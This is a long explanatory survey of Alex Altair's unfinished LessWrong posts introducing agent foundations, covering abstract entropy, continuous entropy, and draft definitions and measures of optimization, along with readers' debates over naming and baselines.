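# Alex Altair's introduction to agent foundations on LessWrong

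## What Altair set out to explain, and which posts exist

Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they behave, mainly to understand the risks from powerful artificial intelligence. An agent, roughly, is a system that models its world and chooses actions to reach goals. Between October 2022 and March 2023, Alex Altair, an independent researcher, published an introduction to some of the ideas behind this research on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss their ideas. The posts cover entropy, optimization, and dynamical systems (a set of possible states and a rule for how each state changes into the next). Altair never finished the series, and it does not reach agents themselves.

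### The field

In most scenarios where AI does catastrophic harm, a powerful system pursues a goal that people did not want it to pursue. The case for worrying about this is older than useful neural networks, and it rests on general claims about intelligence and goals rather than facts about any existing system. Replying to a reader under *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair called these arguments intuitive, meaning that they are good enough to establish the danger but not to show anyone how to build a safe AI. Agent foundations is the attempt to give these arguments a mathematical basis. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work.

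Altair compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a simple formal machine captures everything a step-by-step procedure can compute. The comparison to Newton is a little generous, because Newton had observed orbits to check his theory against. Altair concedes in the agenda that agent foundations has no comparable set of unexplained observations, and is unsure what role experiments could play in the field.

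In most sciences people learn by building prototypes and watching them fail, but Altair argues for starting with theory because there may be no second try with a powerful enough AI. If instead engineers can find and fix the faults of each system before a stronger one arrives, a theory of agents is useful but hardly urgent. According to the Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* page, some researchers believe that AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) requires clearing up the basic confusions about agents, while others prefer more prosaic approaches. Altair does not claim that theory is enough. Since companies are building powerful AI anyway, the agenda calls for a second group of people to study those systems by experiment, in parallel.

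The most basic confusion is over the word "agent", which has no agreed formal definition. Altair's working description is hedged. An agent does something like maximizing a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), and it has something like a model of the world and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. To test candidate definitions, Altair keeps a list of cases that a good one should sort correctly, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle, biological evolution, humans, AIs that only answer questions, and the entire universe. The related notion of an optimizing system also has no formal definition that the field accepts, although, as Altair later wrote in *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they recognize such systems on sight.

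Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they model and act on. The usual mathematical models put the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The agent receives observations through one channel and acts through another, and nothing in the environment can reach it. A real agent is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage or alter it. It is also much smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski set out the resulting problems in *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 text that LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists near the top. These problems include how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider whole, and how it can reason when it has not worked out everything that follows from its own beliefs. Altair takes the embedded view, which explains his otherwise odd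 choice to write about dynamical systems. If the agent is inside the system, the mathematics must describe a whole system whose state could contain an agent, as a dynamical system does.

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The textbook answer is the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Problems arise when a copy of the agent's reasoning exists elsewhere in the world. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A program that treats the other's move as fixed will defect, because defecting scores more against either move, so both copies get 1 point. But copies in the same position make the same move, so the only possible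 results were 3 points each or 1 point each, and this reasoning led to the worse one. Under functional decision theory, which came out of MIRI, an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning runs, so both copies should cooperate.

### Altair's starting point

Altair wrote explainers before becoming a researcher. In 2012 Altair published "An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction" on LessWrong, about an idealized method of prediction that uses every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A decade later the post was still among the site's better-known explainers. In November 2012 Altair also wrote "Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power", which got much less attention. The 2023 drafts on optimization return to the question raised in that post.

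Altair began full-time independent research at the start of 2022. The agenda describes the stage and scope of the work as roughly those of someone starting a PhD, and Altair's mathematical ability as about that of someone halfway through the first semester of graduate school. The one strength Altair claims is "understanding complex concepts and then communicating them to others". Altair thinks one additional person would do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining agent foundations, but judges that a personal advantage in theory outweighs this.

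Explaining is also part of Altair's research method. Altair's stated aim for any concept is to become less confused about it, and trying to explain it to someone else is a very good way to find gaps in one's own understanding. The introductory posts therefore served both to help beginners and to check Altair's work.

### The posts

Altair published a handful of posts with their own titles on LessWrong and thought of them as two sequences (sets of posts meant to be read in order), one on entropy and one on optimization, with a shared reference post on dynamical systems. A search for a LessWrong sequence page titled "Intro to Agent Foundations" found none by Altair. It did find *AIXI Agent foundations*, another author's sequence about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

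Altair was researching optimization and decided that it required a real understanding of entropy, so the posts on entropy came first. Textbooks, encyclopedia articles and popular explainers were disappointing because each covered entropy only as its own discipline uses it. Altair wrote *Introduction to abstract entropy* to supply the missing prerequisite, and *Dealing with infinite entropy* extended it to continuous quantities. Three drafts on optimization followed within a four-day span in March 2023: *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* and *Draft: Detecting optimization*.

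The dates and most of the scores below come from LessWrong's *Entropy* page as of 14 June 2026 and its *Optimization* page as of 13 June 2026. The primer's score comes from LessWrong's *Dynamical systems* page. A score is the total of readers' votes, with established members' votes counting for more.

| Post | Date | Subject | State | Score (date read) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introduction to abstract entropy* | 20 October 2022 | Entropy for sets of distinct states | Finished | 252 (14 June 2026) |
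| *A dynamical systems primer for entropy and optimization* | 10 December 2022 | States and the rules that change them | Finished | 45 (27 February 2026) |
| *Dealing with infinite entropy* | 1 March 2023 | Entropy for continuous quantities | Finished | 76 (14 June 2026) |
| *Draft: Introduction to optimization* | 26 March 2023 | What optimization is and how to measure it | Draft | 43 (13 June 2026) |
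| *Draft: The optimization toolbox* | 28 March 2023 | Further measures built on the first | Draft | 20 (13 June 2026) |
| *Draft: Detecting optimization* | 29 March 2023 | Telling optimization from chance | Draft | 23 (13 June 2026) |

Altair posted one more draft with a title in the same style, "Draft: Inferring minimizers", which has a score of 9. It takes a minute to read and is dated 1 April 2023, so it may well be an April Fools' joke. LessWrong estimates that the two entropy posts take 29 minutes to read and the three March drafts another 29.

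None of the six posts is about agents, which is strange for an introduction to agent foundations. Altair explained why to a reader who suspected that a solar flare would count as optimization under the draft's criteria. Altair answered that it probably would, and so would a ball rolling into a basin. Optimization is the broader and weaker category, agents are a special kind of optimizer, and Altair wanted to understand the general case before the complicated one. On this view, the dangerous AIs will be agents, so the series could not address its motivation in much depth before reaching its second stage.

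### How complete the series is

Altair opened the first optimization draft by admitting that it was unpolished and already behind the author's best understanding. Altair's stated reason for posting it anyway was that the work had already dragged on and "the world is moving too quickly". Altair also wanted people to be able to engage with the research as it was happening, according to the other two drafts. Altair warned that the draft introduction might be heavily rewritten or replaced entirely, and said that the best material was in other, far less developed drafts.

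The draft introduction to optimization contains six notes marked "TODO". One stands in for the acknowledgements, two for illustrations and a passage on the many forms that optimization can take, and three for links to companion posts. *The optimization toolbox* has three more, including one for a calculation that Altair says would be fun to run. *Detecting optimization* has a note in place of an important section of its argument, followed by a heading that reads "Unorganized scraps". The rewrite had not appeared by 8 September 2026, when the introduction was still a draft with empty companion links.

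Altair's first post on entropy announced future posts on continuous spaces, on where the second law of thermodynamics comes from and exactly when it holds, and on how the various named kinds of entropy relate to the abstract one. Only the first of these topics has been covered, in *Dealing with infinite entropy*. LessWrong's entropy page shows no other posts by Altair. The second post gives several results without proof and refers the reader to a "detailed post" for the derivations, in places as if that post already existed. No such post turned up, so a reader who wants to check those results has to derive them alone.

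The optimization sequence is harder to judge because Altair only partly kept some of its promises. In the introduction, Altair said that later posts would measure how robust an optimizing process is, meaning how much one can disturb it before it stops working. Altair begins this work in the toolbox draft but ends unsure whether any single measure will do. The draft also put off the question of how to infer what a system is optimizing for, which *Detecting optimization* took up a day later. Three companion pieces are still missing: one for readers who already know the earlier LessWrong work on optimization, one listing specific ways the framework could help people understand AI, and one with Altair's speculations about applying it to AI risk. The last two matter most because the purpose of the sequence was to understand AI. Without them, readers get definitions and measures but have to take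 their usefulness largely on trust.

Altair seems to have moved on fairly quickly. On 12 May 2023, commenting on another LessWrong post about measuring optimization, Altair pointed to "my open drafts". In a reply to Altair on the Alignment Forum, the researcher Matt MacDermott liked the approach and asked whether work on it had stopped. In the agenda, published on 28 June, Altair writes that, with no outside commitments, Altair drops a task after deciding it is no longer valuable. This may explain the change, though Altair does not specifically apply it to the drafts.

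### What the 2023 agenda takes in and leaves out

The questions behind the drafts remain in the agenda as research problems. They are whether one can define optimization formally, measure how much of it is happening inside a system, and tell from a single state whether optimization will follow. The agenda then turns to agents. Altair wants a proof that any process that succeeds across a wide range of worlds must work out which world it is in and act accordingly. Altair also wants a way to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent, and a theory of powerful optimizers whose effects stay within a limited domain. The tools are probability theory, the theory of computation and dynamical systems.

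The introduction leaves out psychology, the brain and most questions about particular neural networks, among other things. It also leaves out decision theory, even though Altair counts functional decision theory and game theory among the core topics of the field. Altair explains that MIRI had already covered these topics comparatively well, that they had never much interested Altair, and that they did not seem important for the questions Altair cared about. The drafts also had less need for decision theory, because they measure optimization using only a ranking of states from worse to better. A utility function, which also measures how much better one state is than another, becomes necessary when something has to choose between uncertain outcomes, as agents do on Altair's account. Decision theory would therefore have fit naturally in the part of the series that Altair did not write.

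Near the end of the agenda, which came three months after the last of the drafts, Altair wishes for "a better explainer for what we mean by agent foundations" and for why the work is valuable. Altair adds that they are unlikely to write it, though feedback that it would be useful might change that. The entropy and optimization posts introduce the groundwork for one researcher's approach. Altair evidently did not regard them as an introduction to the whole field, and it would be unfair to criticize them for not being one.

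Altair did not later go back to the format. In *About this wiki*, written for the research group Dovetail, Altair says that agent foundations lacks a settled framework and draws on many disciplines, which makes a clear linear outline quite difficult. The wiki instead uses densely linked pages, and readers choose how much background to take in. Dovetail still lists the two entropy posts under *Our Writings*.

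## How the posts explain entropy

In a footnote to *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair explains the choice to start with entropy by saying that optimization is a decrease in entropy, but warns that this phrase hides "innumerable subtleties". To optimize something is to push it into a state that it would be unlikely to reach by chance, so a theory of optimization needs a measure of how unlikely a state is. Entropy is one such measure, and absolute optimization, the main measure in the later drafts, is its close counterpart.

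Altair defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits it takes to pick that state out from a set of possible states. This definition doesn't depend on heat or disorder, which most people associate with entropy from physics. A bit is the information gained by cutting a set of equally likely possibilities in half. With four states A, B, C and D, one question separates A and B from C and D, and a second identifies the state, so each state takes two bits. The first question could instead separate A and C from B and D. The set determines the number of halvings, but the choice of halvings is arbitrary, so a bit need not be located in any particular place. For example, if a box holds an unknown number of balls, whether that number is odd or even is one bit, and removing any ball flips it.

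This leaves open how to pick out the state. Altair calls entropy "subjective" because people must first agree on a strategy for describing states. Once they agree, the entropy is no longer a matter of opinion. No strategy can give every state a short description.

### Labels and questions

One strategy is to label every state with a binary string (a sequence of 0s and 1s), using the shortest strings first. The entropy of a state is then the length of its label. "Low-entropy states are rare because short binary strings are rare," Altair writes. There is one string of length zero (the empty string), two of length one, four of length two, and so on. So in any system at most one state can have an entropy of zero, and at most two can have an entropy of one.

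Take 31 states, which exactly use up the strings of zero to four symbols. Together the labels contain

0×1 + 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×8 + 4×16 = 98

symbols, so the average entropy is 98/31, or about 3.16 bits. More generally, if the longest labels have m symbols and every string up to that length is in use, there are n = 2^(m+1) − 1 states and (m − 1) × 2^(m+1) + 2 symbols. Dividing symbols by states gives an average close to log₂ n − 2 when n is large. Altair drops the 2, because it hardly matters next to log₂ n for a very large set.

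The other strategy comes from the children's game Guess Who?, in which one player picks a card with a face on it and the other finds it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question rules out half the remaining cards, so 32 cards take five questions and n cards take log₂ n. Every card has the same entropy. Altair notes that the formula is exact only when n is a power of two. For 31 cards, it gives about 4.95 bits, but 31 cards can't be split evenly. The best plan finds one card in four questions and the other thirty in five, which averages about 4.97.

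The labels use about 1.8 bits fewer than halving, which looks like the best possible strategy, because a label also carries information in where it ends. Suppose a player asks for the symbols of a label one at a time, and the first is 0. The whole label might be 0, 00 or 0110. Someone who sees the whole label knows which, but the player needs a third possible answer, "all done", besides yes and no. Altair calls this a type of cheating in a game that allows only two answers. Learning only the length of a random label among the 31 gives about 1.79 bits on average (by the formula for unequal probabilities, below). This accounts exactly for the difference, since 3.16 plus 1.79 is 4.95.

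Altair's main example is the Rubik's Cube. It has about 4.3 × 10^19 states, and the base-two logarithm of that number is about 65.2, so a random state takes about 65 bits to specify. Someone labelling the states with binary strings might give the empty string to the solved cube and the next twelve strings, from 0 to 101, to the twelve states a quarter turn away. The solved cube then has zero entropy, and its neighbours have between one and three bits. One could equally give the empty string to a scrambled cube. Altair says people associate low entropy with order because they give short labels to the tidy states they care about, and tidy states are few enough for the short labels to cover them.

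Altair also suggests ranking the cube's states by how many moves they are from solved, with a maximum of 26. This is a rather loose way to count bits. Twelve different states are one move from solved, so the number of moves does not identify a state, and the label has to list the moves themselves. A list of 26 quarter turns, with twelve choices for each, takes about 93 bits, well above the 65 that are enough.

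Identifying a state of the cube with yes-or-no questions takes 65 bits, even if the cube is solved. Altair finds this method more useful for macrostates, which are sets of states that share some property. The macrostate "one move from solved" contains twelve states, so its entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Someone who knows that the cube is one move from solved needs about 3.6 more bits to identify its exact state. Physicists are in a similar position with a gas, since they can measure its temperature but not the velocity of each particle.

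A macrostate's negentropy is the entropy of the whole set minus the entropy of the macrostate, or the number of halvings it takes to get from the whole set to the macrostate. For "one move from solved" this is about 61.6 bits, so a random scramble has one chance in 2^61.6 of ending up there.

### Unequal probabilities

If a friend picks the card "Susan" half the time, it makes sense to ask about Susan first. In general, each question should halve the remaining probability, not necessarily the number of cards. Likely states then get shorter labels than unlikely ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave an example in the 2008 post *Entropy, and Short Codes*. Four states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their labels are 1, 01, 001 and 000. The average length is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four labels of equal length.

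It is tempting to shorten the last label from 000 to 10. But then a listener who hears 1 does not know whether the message is over or a 0 is still to come. To do without an "all done" signal, no label may be the start of another. This rule makes short labels expensive. A label of length L uses up a fraction 2^−L of all long strings, namely those that begin with it, and the fractions for all the labels cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is lowest when each state's fraction equals its probability p, which gives a length of log₂(1/p), or −log₂ p. Averaging over all the states gives the standard formula:

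H = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

This formula defines entropy in information theory and, up to a choice of units, in statistical physics. A switch that is on in 99% of states has about 0.08 bits of entropy instead of one.

Labels of exactly the right length exist only when every probability is a power of one half, though Altair writes as if they always exist. In the comments on Altair's post, Adam Scherlis gives the example of a system with two states, of probability 2/3 and 1/3. Each label needs at least one symbol, but the formula gives 0.92 bits. The formula therefore gives a lower limit, and Yudkowsky notes that one can get as close to it as one likes by encoding many copies of the system in a single message.

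### Continuous states

This approach doesn't work if a state can be any real number in some range. Repeated halving never narrows the range from 0 to 1 down to one exact number, so every state needs infinitely many bits, and it seems that states can't be compared by how many bits they need.

In *Dealing with infinite entropy*, Altair adapts an approach from probability theory. The chance that a dart lands on one exact point of a board is zero, so mathematicians use a density, p(x), which gives probabilities only for ranges. Altair likewise counts the bits needed to narrow x down to a range of width one, instead of the bits needed to identify it exactly. This number is the differential entropy, h(x) = log₂(1/p(x)).

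Suppose the density at x = 1.48 is 0.25. A uniform distribution with that density is four units wide, and two halvings reduce four units to one, so h is 2 bits. Narrowing x to an eighth of a unit takes three more halvings, for five in all. If the density is 2, the matching uniform distribution is half a unit wide, which is already narrower than one unit, and h is −1. A negative number of questions makes no sense, so it is better to read h as a comparison with a range of width one.

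Altair also shows why the difference between two infinite entropies can be finite. If a grid has 1,024 points per unit of the line, a uniform distribution four units wide covers 4,096 points, and picking one out takes 12 bits. A uniform distribution one unit wide covers 1,024 points and takes 10 bits. A finer grid raises both numbers without limit, but the difference stays at 2 bits. In Altair's notation, the entropy is h + M + lim log₂ n, where n is the number of points and M depends on their arrangement. If both distributions use the same grid, M and the infinite term cancel, leaving only the difference in h. If each interval instead has n points regardless of its width, both distributions take log₂ n bits and the difference disappears.

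Altair compares this to people who live at the tops of skyscrapers and have never seen the ground. They cannot tell how tall any tower is, but they can tell which of two is taller and by how many storeys. The analogy works as long as everyone agrees on the height of a storey, and Altair accepts that people have to agree on a unit. A density of 0.25 per metre is 0.0025 per centimetre, so changing the unit raises h from 2 bits to about 8.6 even though nothing in the world has changed. In *davidad's shortform*, the alignment researcher davidad makes the general point that a probability distribution has an entropy only relative to a base measure, which is a decision made beforehand about how much each region of states counts.

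One reader, Dagon, asked why anyone should believe that real systems have infinitely many states rather than just a huge number. Richard Kennaway replied that the method does not depend on the number being infinite. Kennaway argued that if the world is grainy at some unknown scale far below anything people can observe, continuous mathematics is the right way to describe it.

### The dispute over the name

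The longest argument under the first post was about terminology. Scherlis thought Altair had found the right abstract idea but applied the name "entropy" to the wrong part of it. In most fields, "entropy" means the average of log₂(1/p) over a distribution, and the value for a single state has other names, such as "surprisal". Altair calls the value for a single state "entropy" and the average "average entropy". Anyone who learned the word from Altair would have to relearn it to read a textbook.

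Altair's defences included the argument that the average of a thing is usually the same sort of thing, just as an average height is still a height. Scherlis answered that a person's height does not depend on the distribution used for averaging, but log₂(1/p) does. Computing it from one distribution and averaging it over another gives a different quantity, called cross-entropy. Altair replied that in the post a state's entropy is the length of whatever label it has, and that probabilities matter only when looking for the labels with the lowest average length. Scherlis admitted missing this on a first skim. Altair was right about what the post says, but the definition arguably makes the naming problem worse, because the length of an arbitrary label is even further from what physicists mean by entropy.

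Altair had already raised a better defence, based on Kolmogorov complexity, in the first reply to Scherlis's objection. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. The program serves as the label, and changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a constant, so much of the arbitrariness goes away. Altair thinks this is what people mean by "order", and said in the comments that researchers in the field call it "entropy". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that physicists have used it since the 1980s to talk about the entropy of an individual object. In the announcement *Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity* (Ebtekar, 2024), Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter went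 further, arguing that it is the most principled way to define entropy in thermodynamics.

Scherlis had not realized that Altair meant to include this kind of entropy. Scherlis apologized for the confusion and said that this changed a lot, but still did not think it justified the mismatch. Scherlis has the stronger case about the word itself. Specialists often add an adjective to "entropy", as in the title of *A Physical Framework for Algorithmic Entropy* (2026). In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2023), the mathematician John Baez also starts by noting that statistical mechanics and information theory define entropy for a distribution, then shows that Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of it, up to a bounded error.

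Altair conceded that people mean the minimum average in the great majority of cases. Altair was very open to renaming the single-state quantity and preferred "description length", which Scherlis also liked. Altair still wanted some measure for single states, because the upcoming definition of optimization would have to assign a level of optimization to each state. That doesn't require keeping the quantity's original name. In August 2026 the post still had its original wording.

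Nate Soares of MIRI warmly praised the post and called the naming "a bold move", but was unsure about making the same choice. Soares and Scherlis then had a long discussion, and in December 2022 Soares published *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. Soares objects that Kolmogorov complexity counts only the shortest program, although something can also be simple because many programs produce it. In Soares's measure, which is exactly a cross-entropy, two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program. Commenters then showed that for finite strings the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends only on the programming language. Soares still preferred the cross-entropy measure but doubted that Kolmogorov complexity had caused as much trouble as Soares had first suggested in the post.

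Despite the argument, Altair's post came 30th of the 168 in the final vote on LessWrong's best posts of 2022, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). The site had published 5,330 posts in 2022. A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote. Nobody else had reviewed Altair's, so he did, and LessWrong still lists no other review. He wrote that he was "pretty proud" of the craftsmanship and that the post would look great in a printed book.

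## How the drafts define and measure optimization

Altair's drafts describe optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering of its possible states over time. The amount of optimization depends on how unlikely that move was. Measuring it requires a dynamical system, that ordering, and a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the states beforehand. Altair lets whoever does the measuring choose the ordering and the prior, and most objections to the definition are about one of those choices.

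### The three inputs

The draft introduction uses two examples set on Dynasys, an imaginary planet whose clouds hide the ground. In the first, simple probes land all over the planet, roll a long way and end up in clusters, because the surface is full of craters. In the second, a rocket has to carry samples from Dynasys back to Earth.

A state describes the whole system at one moment, so the rocket's state includes its fuel, its computer and the ground beneath it. Because the rule that changes the states is deterministic, each state has exactly one future, called its trajectory. Newtonian mechanics is probably enough to model the probe, but a model of the rocket must be detailed enough to include how atoms form molecules, because the engines depend on chemistry.

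Any two states must be comparable under the ordering, though they can tie. For the probe, lower is better. For the rocket, states with the samples safely on Earth come first, and nearly all other states tie. Nothing in the system has to represent this ordering. Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because something like a crater has no preferences. A state's rank also doesn't depend on what the state will lead to, so samples waiting in an intact rocket on Dynasys rank no higher than samples scattered by an explosion.

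The prior can greatly change how much optimization one measures. Someone who knows about the crater expects the probe to reach the bottom, while someone who sees only a round, cloudy planet expects it to stay roughly where it landed. Suppose the first person gives the probe a 1/2 chance of ending up so low and the second gives it 1/1,024. For the same roll, the formula below gives 1 bit of optimization under the first person's prior and 10 under the second's. For the rocket, one could spread the probability evenly over all the space containing both planets, or only over outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or only over orbits of that energy that pass through the launch site. Each successive prior assumes more and makes the landing less surprising. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose.

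### Counting the bits

Let p_x be the total probability of all the states that rank at least as high as x. Then:

absolute optimization of x = log₂(1/p_x)

relative optimization from x to y = log₂(1/p_y) − log₂(1/p_x) = log₂(p_x/p_y)

Each bit of absolute optimization halves the probability of doing at least as well. In the terms of the first entropy post, it is the negentropy of the macrostate "at least as good as x". Altair works through three coin flips, with more heads ranking higher:

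| Heads | Sequences | Chance of at least this many | Absolute optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | about 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0 bits |

Going from one head to three is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits of relative optimization. Going from three heads back to one is about −2.81 bits, and keeping the same number of heads is zero.

Three fair coin flips average about 0.82 bits of absolute optimization, although nothing is steering them. Altair is a little uneasy that a random state scores above zero, and suggests treating absolute optimization like voltage, where only differences matter. Differences don't entirely fix this, because someone who starts with three tails and flips again also gains 0.82 bits on average. To handle systems that drift up or down by default, Altair defines counterfactual optimization in *The optimization toolbox*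 as one trajectory's relative optimization minus the average over a set of starting states. If every starting point in a crater leads to the bottom, a probe that starts at a typical height has about zero counterfactual optimization.

Altair credits the central idea to Yudkowsky (2008). *Measuring Optimization Power* counts the outcomes that a mind would like at least as much as the actual one, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the negative base-two logarithm. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. If all states are equally likely, this measure equals absolute optimization. Altair removes the mind, so the ordering need not reflect anyone's preferences, and applies the measure to a dynamical system, so that it can compare earlier and later states. Yudkowsky called his quantity "optimization power", but Altair reserves that phrase for bits per unit of time,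 because power in physics is energy per unit of time.

### Surprise and the missing optimizer

In the comments under Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Garrett Baker objected to defining optimization relative to someone's expectations, because a person who knew everything would never be surprised and so would never find an optimizer. Altair replied that the prior should describe what one would expect if no optimizer were present. Another reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot, the robot's success counts as 11 bits of optimization, however sure its builder was that it would succeed. One could even run the experiment with and without the robot to compare the outcomes.

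This answers Baker, but someone still has to decide what the world would be like without the optimizer. Yudkowsky had written about a friend who drives him to the airport by an unfamiliar route. One could measure the friend's optimization against a baseline in which the friend turns at random at each junction. Abram Demski, in a passage quoted under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott's sequel, finds this baseline artificial because no one who knew the friend would expect random turns. To use it, one has to forget the friend's competence but keep all one's other beliefs. Demski suspects that any exact procedure for doing this would already need a way to detect agents.

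A measure of optimization can be wrong even when its baseline is clear. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan imagines someone playing Go well, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to intervene if the moves turn bad. The player is clearly optimizing, but because the play would have been good either way, a measure that compares the result with what would otherwise have happened counts them as doing almost no optimization.

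### Why a rolling ball counts

Altair still counts solar flares and rolling balls as optimization. In *Defining optimization* he calls such cases "boring optimization" and says agents are the more interesting class.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer much more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Neither a crater nor a bottle cap does this, although the person who designed the bottle cap did. Altair's rocket would qualify if its computer searched through possible courses, but not if it followed a fixed table of corrections, however accurately it flew.

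Hubinger and colleagues look inside the system because they want to know what a trained network will do in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a network learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes, and every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it will behave the same either way until it enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. Altair wants a definition that doesn't restrict the mechanism, because he thinks a theory of optimization should cover evolution, which has no target written down anywhere.

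Agents are a special kind of optimizer because they need a way to choose between uncertain results. Altair illustrated this in the discussion under MacDermott's post with states A to E, ranked from worst to best, and a system that starts in C. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. Another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking isn't enough to determine which action is better, so an agent needs a utility function. Natural selection involves no such choice, since mutations occur and some of the organisms die.

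Counting a ball in a valley as an optimizer does little harm, as long as nobody treats a high score as a sign of danger. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint compares this ball with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. Both systems end in the same place, so Altair's basic measure gives them the same number of bits if they have the same prior and starting height. But a barrier stops the lone ball, while a capable robot lifts the ball over it. Flint therefore defines an optimizing system by its tendency to reach a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. The lone ball meets this definition, but much more weakly than the ball with the robot. A satellite does not meet it, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a small push.

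### Robustness and location

In his toolbox draft, Altair suggests a similar test of robustness, which involves changing parts of the starting state. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and a glider gun keeps producing them. One could rank states by their number of gliders, flip a single cell, run the game for 1,000 steps, count the gliders, and repeat for every cell. Altair expects most flips either to make no difference or to wreck the gun.

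The same procedure could locate an optimizer by finding the cells it needs. However, flipping cells in an empty area might create a pattern that flies into the gun and destroys it. Altair would not count those empty cells as part of the optimizer, and hopes that changing one cell at a time will make such accidents rare. Evolution has no location in this sense, since life would soon refill any square mile that someone cleared.

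Altair also proposes plotting optimization over time. A curve that falls before it rises could indicate an agent that accepts worse states now for better ones later. This is weak evidence on its own, because a ball rolling fast enough to cross a ridge into a deeper hole would produce the same curve.

Bottle caps show why we need more than one of these measures. Altair says counterfactual optimization makes it possible to discuss bottle caps precisely. A reader of the toolbox draft replied that a cap is not an optimizer because it stops holding the water in when its surroundings change, which is a matter of robustness. The reader seems to be right. A capped bottle keeps its water much better than open bottles do, so the counterfactual measure alone would give the cap a high score.

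### Choosing the ordering afterwards

Any trajectory can be counted as optimization if the ordering of states is chosen afterward, because its last state can be put at the top. For example, someone could flip a coin 20 times and then declare the resulting sequence the best of the 2^20 possibilities, which would count as 20 bits of optimization. In *Detecting optimization*, Altair answers this problem with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

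He begins with 20 heads in a row, giving a prior probability of 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.0001 to a trick coin that always lands heads. The fair coin has about one chance in a million of producing this result and the trick coin is certain to, which makes the trick coin about 105 times as likely. A jumbled sequence also has a trick coin that is certain to produce it, but there are 2^20 such coins, one for each sequence. If they share the prior of 0.0001 equally, then after any jumbled sequence the fair coin is still about 10,000 times as likely as the matching trick coin.

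Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity to extend this beyond coins. A state is suspicious if the shortest program that produces it is much shorter than the state itself. This catches patterns that people would miss, such as the binary digits of pi. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in *Measuring Optimization Power* that one should credit a system with a goal only if stating the goal and the system's power shortens the total description of what happens.

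This draft is missing a planned section connecting complexity to every computable ordering, but part of the argument is easy to supply. Suppose the states are strings of n binary symbols, all equally likely, and one of them has k bits of absolute optimization. Only 2^(n−k) states rank at least that high. A program for the ordering and the state's position among those top states are therefore enough to identify it, which takes about n − k bits plus the length of the program. If the ordering is simple and k is large, the state must be compressible. A rigged ordering doesn't shorten the description in this way, because its program has to contain the state it ranks highly, so the remedy does defeat the original objection.

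Altair suggested in May 2023 that a system is objectively being optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling, but he was still working through the mathematics, and the idea does not yet provide a way to detect optimization. It has a problem in closed systems whose rule can also run backwards, as the basic laws of physics more or less can. If the final state has a short description, running the rule in reverse recovers the first state, so the first state has a short description too, longer only by the rule and the number of steps. The complexity of the whole system therefore hardly changes. The rocket on Dynasys is about as compressible before launch as after landing, if all the exhaust and waste heat are counted. To see complexity fall, someone has to choose which part of the system to look at.

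Other gaps are that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and that simple states can arise without anything most people would call an optimizer, as when water freezes. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that the extremes of an optimization problem are more likely to be simple under certain circumstances. This lends some support to Altair's approach but doesn't show that a simple state results from optimization. In *Inferring minimizers*, Altair asks how to apply the idea to trajectories but breaks off before answering.

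One also needs some idea of what optimizers do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a 10-bit result has only one chance in 1,024 of arising without an optimizer, but if every plausible optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, the result is evidence against one. Altair's other suggestions look more practical. They include checking whether the process still works in other environments, much as Flint would, and looking inside it for a stored criterion, sensors and actuators.

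### Rankings without distances

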